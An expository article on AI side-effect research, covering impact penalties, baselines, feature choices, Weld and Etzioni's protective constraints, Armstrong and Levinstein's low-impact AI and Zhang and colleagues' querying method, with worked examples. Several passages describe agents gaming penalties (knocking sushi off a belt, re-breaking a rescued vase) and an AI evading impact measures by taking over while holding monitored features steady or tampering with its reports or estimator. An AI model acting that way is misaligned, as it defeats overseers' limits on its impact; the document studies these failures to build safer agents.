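# Describing the world by features to define side effects, and why this is hard outside grid worlds

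## Side effects, impact penalties and states described by features

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings and that its task did not require. The agent may be a household robot, a character in a simulated world or a program that operates other software. An impact measure scores how much the agent has changed the world, so that its designer can penalise or limit the change. Any such measure needs a definition of change. A simple approach is to describe the state of the world as a set of features, such as the position of a box or the state of a door, and to count a feature as changed if its value is different. The designer then specifies which features may change.

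Describing states by features works well in small simulations. In a house or an office, someone has to decide which features to use and a device has to measure their values, and both are hard.

### The vase and the list of forbidden outcomes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the field its standard example. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The problem comes from the reward, not from a fault in the learning. A reward that depends on one aspect of the room gives every other aspect a weight of zero, so even a tiny saving of time can outweigh a lot of breakage. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used the same vase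 to define side effects, explaining that the breakage is one because the robot could have crossed the room without it.

Penalising the robot for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every such disruption. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, called explicit lists of safety constraints "labor-intensive and brittle" and did not expect them to generalise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, raised a similar doubt about features. They wrote that defining disruptions by features fixed in advance may be enough for an agent with a narrow range of surroundings, but that it takes a lot of human input and probably will not scale.

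Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect side effects with the frame problem of early AI, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. A designer knows what the task should change, but nobody writes down everything else, nearly all of which should stay the same. Researchers hope that impact measures can replace this missing list with a general rule. Amodei and colleagues make two observations that support this hope. Knocking over furniture is bad for many different tasks, and people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

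### A room with sixteen states

Most of this work uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting in steps. In an invented example, a robot with muddy wheels starts in the south-west cell of a two-by-two room and has to reach the north-east cell. A clean carpet covers the north-west cell, and a closed door separates the south-west cell from the south-east one.

A state is a full description of the room at one moment, for example that the robot is in the south-west cell, the door is closed and the carpet is clean. The actions are to move to a neighbouring cell, to open or close the door from either side, and to wait. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. In this room every action succeeds. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the running example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee.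 Such a robot might succeed in moving only nine times out of ten. The reward is a number attached to each action in each state, here 10 for arriving in the north-east cell and −1 for every action except waiting. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything that helps to predict the next one.

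Describing each state by its feature values is more useful than numbering the states, because it makes clear when two states differ only in one feature, such as the door. The robot has 4 possible positions, the door has 2 values (open, closed) and the carpet has 2 (clean, dirty), which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. An MDP whose states are combinations of feature values is called a factored MDP.

Describing states by features was first attractive because it made models smaller. The office example in Boutilier and colleagues has six features: the robot's location (five values), the tidiness of the laboratory (five values), and four true-or-false facts about mail and coffee. That gives 400 states, so a full table of transition probabilities for a single action would need 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. A factored model of moving the robot needs only 66, because the move affects only the robot's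 location, while mail, coffee requests and mess follow their own simple patterns. Features also provide a simple way to define what an action does. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) defines the effects of an action as the set of features whose next values have different probabilities under that action than under a default one. If the default is to wait, the only effect of opening a closed door is on the feature that records whether the door is open.

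### Task reward minus a penalty

To discourage side effects, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state with which the actual state is compared, and d measures the distance between them. The number λ sets the penalty per unit of distance. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) had already given a penalty of this form in different notation.

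If the penalty weight λ is too small, the agent does the damage despite the penalty, and if it is too large, the agent gives up on its task. A value in between deters needless damage but allows side effects that the task requires. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty for breaking a vase should outweigh the few seconds that the robot saves by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs should not outweigh the reward for making an omelette. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too. Designers usually find λ by trial. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed number with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and offers formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

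The simplest d for a factored state counts the features whose values differ. It ignores how much each feature changed, so a carpet with one muddy track and a ruined carpet both count as one change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own measure, which compares probability distributions without accounting for how near one state is to another. A small displacement and a catastrophe can therefore receive the same score. Other choices of d depend on what the agent could still reach or achieve afterwards.

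Using the starting state as the baseline, which is the natural first choice, gives an agent reason to stop other people and processes from changing the world, because it is penalised for every departure from that state. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reduce its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before anyone eats it.

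The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. For Armstrong and Levinstein, this is the world in which the AI was never turned on. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, the vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting its reward the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A later variant, the stepwise inaction baseline, uses the state that would have come about had the agent skipped only its latest action. This removes the agent's incentive to undo the task, but also its incentive to repair harm it has caused. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase indoors. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts the door.

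What counts as "doing nothing" is not always clear. A car that does nothing on a motorway will crash, and Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box is not really passive if it suddenly stops.

### The same room under three descriptions

Suppose d counts the features that differ from the baseline, excluding the robot's position, since counting position would penalize the task itself. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the designer applies the penalty only once, to the state in which the robot stops. Nothing in the room changes by itself, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. The robot has four plans worth considering: cross the carpet (two actions), open the door and go through (three actions), open the door, go through and close it again (four actions), or stay put. With λ = 4, the totals are as follows.

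| Plan | Task reward | Total if d counts door and carpet | Total if d counts carpet only | Total if d counts door, carpet and floor marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | 8 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Go through the door, leave it open | 7 | 3 | 7 | −5 |
| Go through the door, close it | 6 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty counts changes to both the door and the carpet, the robot takes the considerate route and shuts the door after itself. If the penalty leaves out the door, opening it incurs nothing beyond the penalty for the action itself, so the robot leaves it open, even though the room, the robot and λ are unchanged. If the designer restores the door and adds a feature for the scuff that each move leaves on the floor, any plan that involves moving has a negative total, so the robot stays where it is. If the designer had forbidden all changes to these features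 instead of penalizing them, the robot could not move.

Lowering λ to a value between 2 and 3 makes the robot follow the careful plan under the third description. Below 2 it dirties the carpet, and above 3 it does not move. Without the scuffs, any λ above 2 would have worked. If each move leaves two marks, one per wheel, no value of λ makes the robot go through the door and close it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the range of useful values can be very small, and that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

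Adding detail therefore does not solve the problem of missing features. A complete physical description would be the worst choice because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, anything an agent does or doesn't do changes the arrangement of particles. A coarser description is needed, and the choice of description determines what counts as change. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan is either a constant part of the room or constantly changing, depending on the representation and the distance measure. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and neutral about what people value, and she named the representation as one place where human preferences could enter. In the invented room, they entered when somebody chose to include the door as a feature and leave out the scuffs.

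### What a grid world supplies for free

Researchers have tested many of these ideas in grid worlds, small simulated worlds of square cells in which the program stores the exact state of every object. In Leike and colleagues' suite, the grids are at most ten cells by ten, and the agent can move left, right, up or down. In the grid that tests for side effects, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a shorter route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or a longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per step. The researchers grade it on a second score, hidden from the agent, which deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

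They could write that second score because the box is the only thing in the grid that the agent could disturb. The vase problem, in which the designer forgets things such as sockets and walls, cannot arise when the designer has put in every object by hand. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) also sets its example in a grid, with doors, carpets, boxes and a switch as features. Its agent knows the whole MDP and leaves alone any feature that the user has not given it permission to change. "Doing nothing" is also easy to define in a grid, because it is either already an available action or easily added as one.

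Leike and colleagues defend such simple worlds as a minimal check, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves there is unlikely to behave well anywhere harder. The argument is sound, but it applies only to algorithms that fail the check. A pass shows only that the penalty works once somebody has supplied the right features.

Grid worlds also remove the question of how the agent learns a feature's value. In the mailroom, the office robot in Boutilier and colleagues has a sensor that detects waiting mail 92 per cent of the time and reports mail that is not there 5 per cent of the time. Anywhere else, the sensor always reports that there is no mail. A penalty based on similar readings of a door or a carpet would penalise the robot for changes that never happened and miss some that did. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures apply only to relatively simple settings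 such as grid worlds, mainly because they require states that the agent can observe, and advanced agents work in surroundings that nobody can observe in full. Better sensors would solve only part of this problem. Even if a robot could read every value in the room without error, someone would still have to decide that the penalty should count changes to the door but not the scuffs.

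## From protected facts to billions of coarse features, 1994–2017

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, left that decision to the user, twenty-two years before the vase became the standard example. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper is about planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. One of their imagined agents repairs a pothole and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Another gets disk use below 90 per cent, as its user wanted, by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

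Their planner describes the world by predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects, such as "paper.tex is a file". Each statement is in effect a feature with two values. The user protects some of them with two commands, *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

### Two commands for a planner

Under dont-disturb(C), the agent may never make the condition C false. The definition compares the starting state with the state after every single action in the plan: any instance of C that is true at the start must be true after each action. To protect documents, the user writes

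dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file) )

where f stands for any file name. Deleting a file makes the right-hand half false, so the agent may delete only what is already on tape.

A dont-disturb constraint only preserves what already holds, so the agent does not have to repair anything. If C is the condition that all of one person's files are read-protected, and one of them is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable. This also means that no set of dont-disturb constraints can be inconsistent, whereas no algorithm can check the consistency of ordinary behavioural rules in every case. Weld and Etzioni allow the user to write dont-disturb(P and not P). The agent applies each half separately, so it must leave every instance of P at its present value.

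Under restore(C), condition C has to hold again only when the plan is finished. With restore(compressed(f)), for example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards. The user's order overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint, so an agent under a dont-disturb constraint on valuable files must refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting them.

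To enforce dont-disturb, the planner runs a test before it adds an action to its plan. It compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Deleting paper.tex would break the tape constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- It can *disavow* the problem if the effect was already true at the start, for example if there never was such a file.
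- It can *confront* an effect that occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the action runs.
- It can *evade* the violation by adding steps that keep the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape.
- It can *refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Since paper.tex exists and deletion always removes it, only the last two remain open. The test takes little computation, growing with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to a numerical score for world states partly to save computation. Their agent can stop at the first acceptable plan, while an agent with a score may have to examine every plan to find the best one.

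For restore, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals. It must also check whether the clean-up makes a new mess, since wiping a counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. This procedure can fail if the planner starts with an action that makes an irreversible mess when a tidier action would have achieved the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this failure in the cases they tried, and they suggest that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

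The pothole example is harder to handle than the examples with files. To keep oil off the highway, a programmer must supply a predicate for oil on the road, write a constraint that uses it, and include the leak in the description of driving the steamroller. If any of these is missing, the planner finds no conflict. The planner also relies on action descriptions that list every change. For instance, the description of moving block A from B to C must include both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. Programmers can list nearly every change a delete command makes, but they can hardly do so for road works.

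The method also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely, that its actions have predictable results and that nothing else changes the world. The definition uses the starting state as its baseline, so if another user unpacked a file halfway through the plan, that change would count against the agent. Weld and Etzioni considered letting the user name whose actions the agent should guard against, but expected people to find such an agent extremely annoying, partly because it might tidy up while they were still working. They left open how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

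### Watching facts that nobody minds about

Armstrong and Levinstein were considering a far more powerful AI, which might shut down the internet in order to filter spam. They expected any list of prohibitions for such a system to keep growing with its abilities. They therefore proposed monitoring an enormous number of facts, most of them unimportant, instead of protecting only the important ones.

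The idea first appeared on a web forum, in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), which suggested measurements such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Armstrong and Levinstein's later paper lists the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought that a superintelligent AI would need millions or billions of such features. Nobody minds a small change in the pressure over Dhaka, but they hoped that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing at least some of the features.

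The method sorts possible worlds into cells. Each feature has a set of values, with a continuous quantity such as pressure divided into ranges, and two worlds belong to the same cell if all their features agree. The AI then estimates the probability of each cell in two cases, with itself switched on and with itself never switched on. To give the second case a probability above zero, the designers send the starting signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The penalty is the largest difference over all cells v:

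R = max over v of | P(v if the AI is on) − P(v if the AI is off) |

Without cells, the comparison would be useless, because any exactly described world either contains the running AI or does not, and so has probability zero in one of the two cases.

Using probabilities also handles accidents that nobody could foresee. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The result matters a lot, but nobody could have predicted that serving apricots would make either result more likely, so R stays close to zero.

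In the comments under the 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty would make an AI more intrusive. He argued that the effects of every act spread, so an AI that wanted the world to match its "off" state would use vast technology to force the world back to that state. Paul Christiano gave two replies. First, the reward for the task has an upper limit and the AI can always do nothing, so it will not choose a plan whose penalty exceeds that limit. Second, the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and although a sneeze may lead to a hurricane, it does not change the AI's estimate of the chance of one.

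Another commenter, wedrifid, then gave an example of a consequence that the AI could foresee. Researchers ask it a mathematical question, and it realises that the answer will lead them to a new energy technology. Staying silent would also give them information, so the AI expects a large impact whatever it does and has a reason to suppress that impact. Christiano fell back on a design that counts only impact in the first hour and destroys the machine before anyone reads the answer. Yudkowsky replied that the safety then came from the time limit and the destruction, not from the impact measure, which seems right for that design. Christiano's point about beliefs protects against penalties for chaos, but people build an AI for effects that they can foresee.

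The 2017 paper handles this by exempting the AI's message from the penalty. It compares the world in which the AI sent a message with one in which a random generator happened to produce the same message. The penalty then covers everything else the AI does, but Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous.

### Three features and two formulas

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory, and its designers watch three features: whether the air pressure in Dhaka is high or low, whether the Shanghai index closes up or down, and whether the factory's district uses more than 550 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity that day. These features have eight possible combinations, or cells. With the AI off, the pressure and the index behave like fair coins, and the chance of high electricity use is 0.2. Running the machines day and night would raise that chance to 0.8 without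 affecting the other two features.

The cell with high pressure, a rising index and high electricity use then goes from 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The other three cells with high use also go from 0.05 to 0.2, and the four cells with low use go from 0.2 to 0.05. The largest difference, R, is 0.15.

If electricity were the only feature, R would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding two features that the AI does not affect has cut the penalty to a quarter of that, 0.15, and thirty more of the same kind would cut it to about one seven-billionth. Armstrong and Levinstein expected that adding features would instead make it rapidly harder for an AI to outwit its designers. The designers could offset the shrinkage by raising the penalty weight λ, but they would have to double it for each unaffected feature.

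The paper mentions that "softer" versions of the maximum might work. Armstrong's earlier post instead adds up the differences over all cells. In the factory, this sum is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 out of a possible 2, however many unaffected features the designers add. But the sum can overstate tiny changes. If the AI shifts each of a billion independent coin-like features from a probability of 0.5 to 0.5001, the total is almost 2, as high as for a catastrophe.

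Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, restate the proposal in a form that fits a Markov decision process. Each feature is a function φᵢ that turns a state s into a number, and the feature vector Φ(s) is the list of all these numbers. The baseline state sᵇ, which may be uncertain, has a vector Φ(sᵇ) of its own. The impact is a divergence D between the two vectors, for which Naiff and Goel suggest, as one example, the expected size of the largest difference:

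D = E[ maxᵢ | φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(sᵇ) | ]

This measure compares the values of features, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's original compares the probabilities of whole combinations. The table applies it to the factory, ignoring chance for now, and adds a plan in which the AI speculates in steel shares. The last column shows how much each feature usually varies from day to day.

| Feature | AI off | Machines run day and night | AI speculates in shares | Usual daily swing |
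|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure in Dhaka (hPa) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,008 | 4 |
| Shanghai index (points) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,940 | 20 |
| Electricity use (MWh) | 500 | 650 | 500 | 100 |
| Largest difference, raw numbers | 0 | 150 | 60 | |
| Largest difference, in usual swings | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | |

Running the machines has the larger impact in raw numbers, but speculation does if the designers divide each difference by the feature's usual swing. The formula has no explicit weights, so the units serve as weights. Only the largest difference counts, so an AI that has already moved the index by three times its usual swing can also raise electricity use by 300 MWh without adding to its penalty.

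Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose the index closes at 2,980 or 3,020 with equal probability, whether the AI is on or off. If the two outcomes are independent, they differ by 40 points half the time, so D is at least 20 for an AI that has done nothing. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had warned against this order of calculation, using a hurricane as its example, and recommended estimating the two probabilities first and then subtracting. Naiff and Goel themselves want a measure to count only predictable effects. Comparing the average values of each feature would remove the 20 points, but an AI could then, without penalty, turn a steady index into a gamble between boom and collapse with the same average.

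### Coarse enough and fine enough

Both versions need features coarse enough to leave out atomic detail but fine enough to register real damage. Naiff and Goel ask for a level of detail at which a change in a feature means something important has happened. They add that the features should stay the same when a low-impact agent is present. To apply that test, a designer must already know which agents have a low impact, which is what the measure was meant to determine.

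Physical size is no substitute for this knowledge. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being would move a trivial amount of matter in comparison, so a list of large objects and their positions would give more weight to the orbital shift than to human extinction.

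The ranges matter as well. If the designers divide the Shanghai index into steps of a hundred points, a fall from 3,001 to 2,999 counts as a change, but a fall from 3,099 to 3,001 does not. Some features have to be left out. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it would reveal whether the AI was on, but they would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

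It is easy to think of a harm that changes none of the listed features. The factory AI could poison one family's well, or erase the only photographs of somebody's parents, without affecting the air pressure in Dhaka or the rotation of Io. Armstrong and Levinstein were trying to prevent a takeover, so the omission is reasonable for their purpose. But a robot that breaks a vase would incur no penalty under their list, even with a billion entries. Weld and Etzioni's user could protect the vase with one line, but only if she thought to include it.

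An AI can also cause great harm while keeping the features unchanged. The 2012 post concedes that an AI might take over the cosmos while holding GDP steady, or, more plausibly, interfere with whatever reports GDP to it. Armstrong proposed adding more measurements, taken in more varied ways, until a takeover was no longer worth the risk for the small reward on offer. The 2017 paper adds that the features are meant to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes, since one that already controlled the world could set them to any values it liked.

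That paper also argues that the features don't need precise definitions. For example, the designers could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire would carry something else, perhaps noise, but its signal would still help sort worlds into cells. This approach works against an AI that disturbs the exchange while pursuing another goal, but it is weak against an AI that is trying to keep its penalty down, because imitating a signal on a wire is much easier than keeping a stock exchange running.

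Naiff and Goel offer another defense of using unimportant features. They point out that people would call the disappearance of the moon a high impact mostly because of its consequences. A feature can stand in for something people care about if a significant change in the feature always comes with a significant change in that thing. This condition prevents false alarms but not missed harms. To prevent missed harms, at least one listed feature must change whenever something people care about changes. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that this holds for a bid for power, given enough features, but they offer no proof and report no experiment.

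The approach has two practical advantages. Naiff and Goel observe that an AI gains nothing by building a second machine to do the damage for it, because the features describe the world and not the AI's own abilities. The AI also needs no sensor in Dhaka, since it only has to estimate what the pressure there would be. But relying on estimates makes the penalty only as good as the AI's model of the world, and gives the AI a reason to adopt a model in which its plans look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein considered an AI that alters the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They could argue that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment, but they did not find the argument fully reassuring.

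Armstrong and Levinstein leave the choice of features to the designers and ask only for a broad and varied set. Naiff and Goel would draw on many people's judgements. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on values, since people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that it is a large change. Where judgements differ, they suggest taking the highest, so that an act counts as high-impact if anyone judges it so. This is a cautious rule for invasions, but in a house it would let one person who minds scuffs on the floor keep the robot from moving.

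## Free, locked and unknown features in a factored decision process, 2017–2018

Zhang and colleagues gave the decision back to one user in one house, but they reversed the default. Weld and Etzioni's planner could alter anything the user had not protected, so whatever she forgot was at risk. The newer agent may alter only what the user has explicitly permitted. If she forgets a feature, the agent leaves it alone, which usually means a longer route instead of a broken vase. Sometimes no route remains, so the agent can ask the user a question before it sets off. Most of the paper is about how to choose that question well.

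In December 2017, Satinder Singh, one of the three University of Michigan researchers who developed the method, presented it in a talk, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Singh, 2017). He gave the talk at *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop that Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues held. The full paper followed in 2018.

### A house with seven unknown features

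The house is a grid with three doors, three boxes, a carpet and a switch. The robot starts in the bottom left corner. Door d1 is open, doors d2 and d3 are closed, the carpet is clean and the switch is on. The user tells the robot to turn the switch off as quickly as it safely can.

The shortest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The other three go through door d1, which is already open, and then door d2, which the robot has to open. They differ in whether the robot pushes box b1 aside, pushes box b2 aside, or goes around all the boxes. Zhang and colleagues rank these four routes without giving their lengths. The step counts below are invented, and so is the last row, a long detour that changes nothing.

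| Route | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 4 |
| Past box b1 | b1, d2 | 6 |
| Past box b2 | b2, d2 | 7 |
| Round the boxes | d2 | 9 |
| Detour | none | 15 |

The agent sorts the features into three sets:

- *Free* features are those it knows it may change. The task itself implies that the robot's position and the switch are free.
- *Locked* features are those it knows it must never change, such as a priceless vase that the user has mentioned.
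- *Unknown* features are the rest. Here they are the three doors, the three boxes and the carpet.

The user has only two sets of features, free and locked, because she either minds a change or does not. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge is incomplete but never wrong, so every feature the agent counts as free is also free for the user, and likewise for locked features. If she gave permission to dirty the hall carpet and the agent thought she meant the lounge carpet, the safety guarantee would fail.

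The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user answers a question about it. Zhang and colleagues say so many features are unknown because people lack the time, patience or foresight to go through everything in a house, and because they may wrongly expect a machine to know that a cat will escape through an open door.

Because the agent can ask the user, its model can leave out some of what she knows, as long as it includes the things the agent might disturb. The boxes, for example, may contain fragile objects. The user knows what is in each box, but no feature in the model records it. The agent asks only whether it may move the box, and the user answers from what she knows about the contents.

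### The linear program

A policy is *safely optimal* if it has the highest expected total reward among policies that never visit a state where a locked or unknown feature has changed. Zhang and colleagues find such a policy with a linear program, a method for maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations or inequalities.

The variables are *occupancy measures*. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Later visits count for less if the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a visit that is certain to happen after two steps counts as 0.81. With γ = 1, x is an ordinary expected count. The program is:

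maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions, subject to

- *flow*: Σ x(s′, a′) over all a′ = γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) over all s and a, + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′
- *safety*: x(s, a) = 0 for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

Here r(s, a) is the reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is the starting state s₀ and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise multiplies each reward by the number of times the agent collects it, which gives the total expected reward.

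The flow constraint keeps the counts consistent with how the world works. The agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, plus once in the state where it starts. Without this constraint, the program could count a thousand visits to the switch even if the agent never travelled there. The safety constraint sets the number of visits to forbidden states to zero.

Together, the two constraints also rule out actions that lead to those states. Suppose the robot is beside the carpet, and a step forward leads to a state in which the carpet is dirty. The safety constraint sets visits to that state to zero. The flow constraint then requires arrivals there to be zero too, so the robot can't take the step. The same holds if the robot is only passing the carpet but has a one per cent chance of slipping onto it, because that chance makes the expected number of visits more than zero. *Querying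 to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), a sequel about agents that start without any safe policy, suggests replacing the zero with an upper limit where actions have uncertain results.

The sequel also explains how to turn the solution back into a policy. In each state it visits, the agent chooses an action with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state. If the counts for a cell are 0.6 for going north and 0.2 for going east, the agent goes north with probability 0.75.

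The program contains no penalty weight λ, so the designer has nothing to tune. But the agent can't accept a trivial change to save a lot of effort. It would walk a thousand steps to avoid opening a door, unless somebody told it that the door was free to change.

The rule also covers every state along the way, not just the last one, so opening d2 and shutting it again is as much a violation as leaving it open. In this respect an unknown feature resembles a condition that Weld and Etzioni's user had protected in both directions, with dont-disturb(P and not P).

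The program has a variable for every state-action pair, so solving it can take too long for a large MDP. Zhang and colleagues mention that a programmer could also express the same rule by deleting the unsafe actions from the model or by subtracting a heavy penalty for reaching an unsafe state. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but they may lose the guarantee that the policy is safe, that it is the best one, or both.

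### Which features are worth asking about

If the agent asked the user about each of seven unknown features, several of the questions would be pointless. To find out which, it could solve the linear program for each of the 128 ways of locking some of these features and freeing the rest. The best policy in each case is a *dominating policy*, and a feature is *relevant* if some dominating policy changes it.

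An algorithm called DomPolicies finds the same policies with less work. It starts with an empty list of relevant features and solves the program with none of the unknown features locked. It adds whatever the best policy changes to the list. Then it locks subsets of the list, smallest first, solves again, and adds any new features that turn up. It stops when the list has ceased to grow and it has dealt with every subset. In the house, five solutions are enough:

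| Unknown features locked | Best route | Features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| none | across the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | past b1 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | past b2 | b2, d2 |
| carpet, d2 | detour | none |
| carpet, b1, b2 | round the boxes | d2 |

The list now contains the carpet, b1, b2 and d2, which have sixteen subsets. DomPolicies skips the other eleven with a simple test. After solving for a subset, it stores the locked features and the features that the best route changed. If a later subset includes all the stored locked features and none that the route changes, the route is still available, and it is still the best because locking more features can only remove other routes.

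Seven of the eleven subsets leave the carpet unlocked, so the four-step route across it remains the best. In another, the carpet and b2 are locked, but the agent can still go past b1. In the last three, the carpet and d2 are locked along with one or both boxes, and the agent has already found that locking the carpet and d2 forces it to take the detour. If the house had no detour, the algorithm would record that no safe policy exists when that pair is locked and would skip the same three subsets.

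Box b3 and door d3 are never added to the list. The best route leaves them alone whatever the user permits, so asking about them could not change the robot's plan. The same is true of d1, which the robot walks through without closing. To prove that the algorithm misses no relevant feature, Zhang and colleagues take any set of locked features and divide it into those on the final list and those off it. DomPolicies has already found the best policy when only the listed features are locked. That policy changes none of the unlisted features, because any feature it changed would be on the list, so it is still the best policy when they are locked too.

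Relevance depends on the task. If the user wanted something from behind b3, that box might matter and the carpet might not. Relevance also depends on the accuracy of the robot's model. A robot whose model wrongly allowed it to squeeze past b1 would never ask about that box.

In the worst case, DomPolicies solves one program for every subset of the relevant features, but it often needs far fewer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can cross any of n carpets to reach the switch and always prefers carpets earlier in the row. The algorithm then solves only n + 1 programs, starting with no carpets locked and locking the next carpet in the row each time.

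### One question, chosen by regret

Zhang and colleagues focus on an agent that may ask the user only one question, about at most k features. The user says whether the agent may change each of these features. In an example from their slides, the agent asks "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" and the user replies that it may move box 1 but not box 2.

The value of a question depends on answers that the agent does not have yet. Let q be the features in the question, and let C be the unknown features that are really free. After the reply, the agent may change the features that belong to both, in addition to those it already knew were free. The value of its best safe policy at that point is u(q, C). The researchers then define:

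- pairwise maximum regret: PMR(q, q′) = max over C of [ u(q′, C) − u(q, C) ]
- maximum regret: MR(q) = max over q′ of PMR(q, q′)
- minimax-regret query: the question q with the smallest MR(q)

The pairwise maximum regret of q against q′ is the most that the agent could lose by asking q instead of q′. The maximum regret of q is the largest such loss over all alternative questions of the same size. It is the agent's loss if an adversary, after hearing q, picks both the alternative question and the user's true wishes to make that loss as large as possible. The agent chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret.

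In the house, the value of a route is minus its number of steps. The table shows the worst case for each possible question about one or two of the relevant features.

| Question about | Worst case for this question | Steps after the best alternative question | Steps after this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | carpet locked, d2 free | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| d2 | carpet free, d2 locked | 4 | 15 | 11 |
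| b1, or b2 | carpet free | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| carpet and d2 | carpet locked, b1 and d2 free | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| carpet and b1, or carpet and b2 | carpet locked, b1 and d2 free | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| any two without the carpet | carpet free, all others locked | 4 | 15 | 11 |

If the agent can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the user says no and the agent takes the 15-step detour when asking about d2 would have led to a 9-step route, so the regret is 6. The regret isn't measured against the 6-step route past b1 because that route needs two permissions and the agent can ask for only one.

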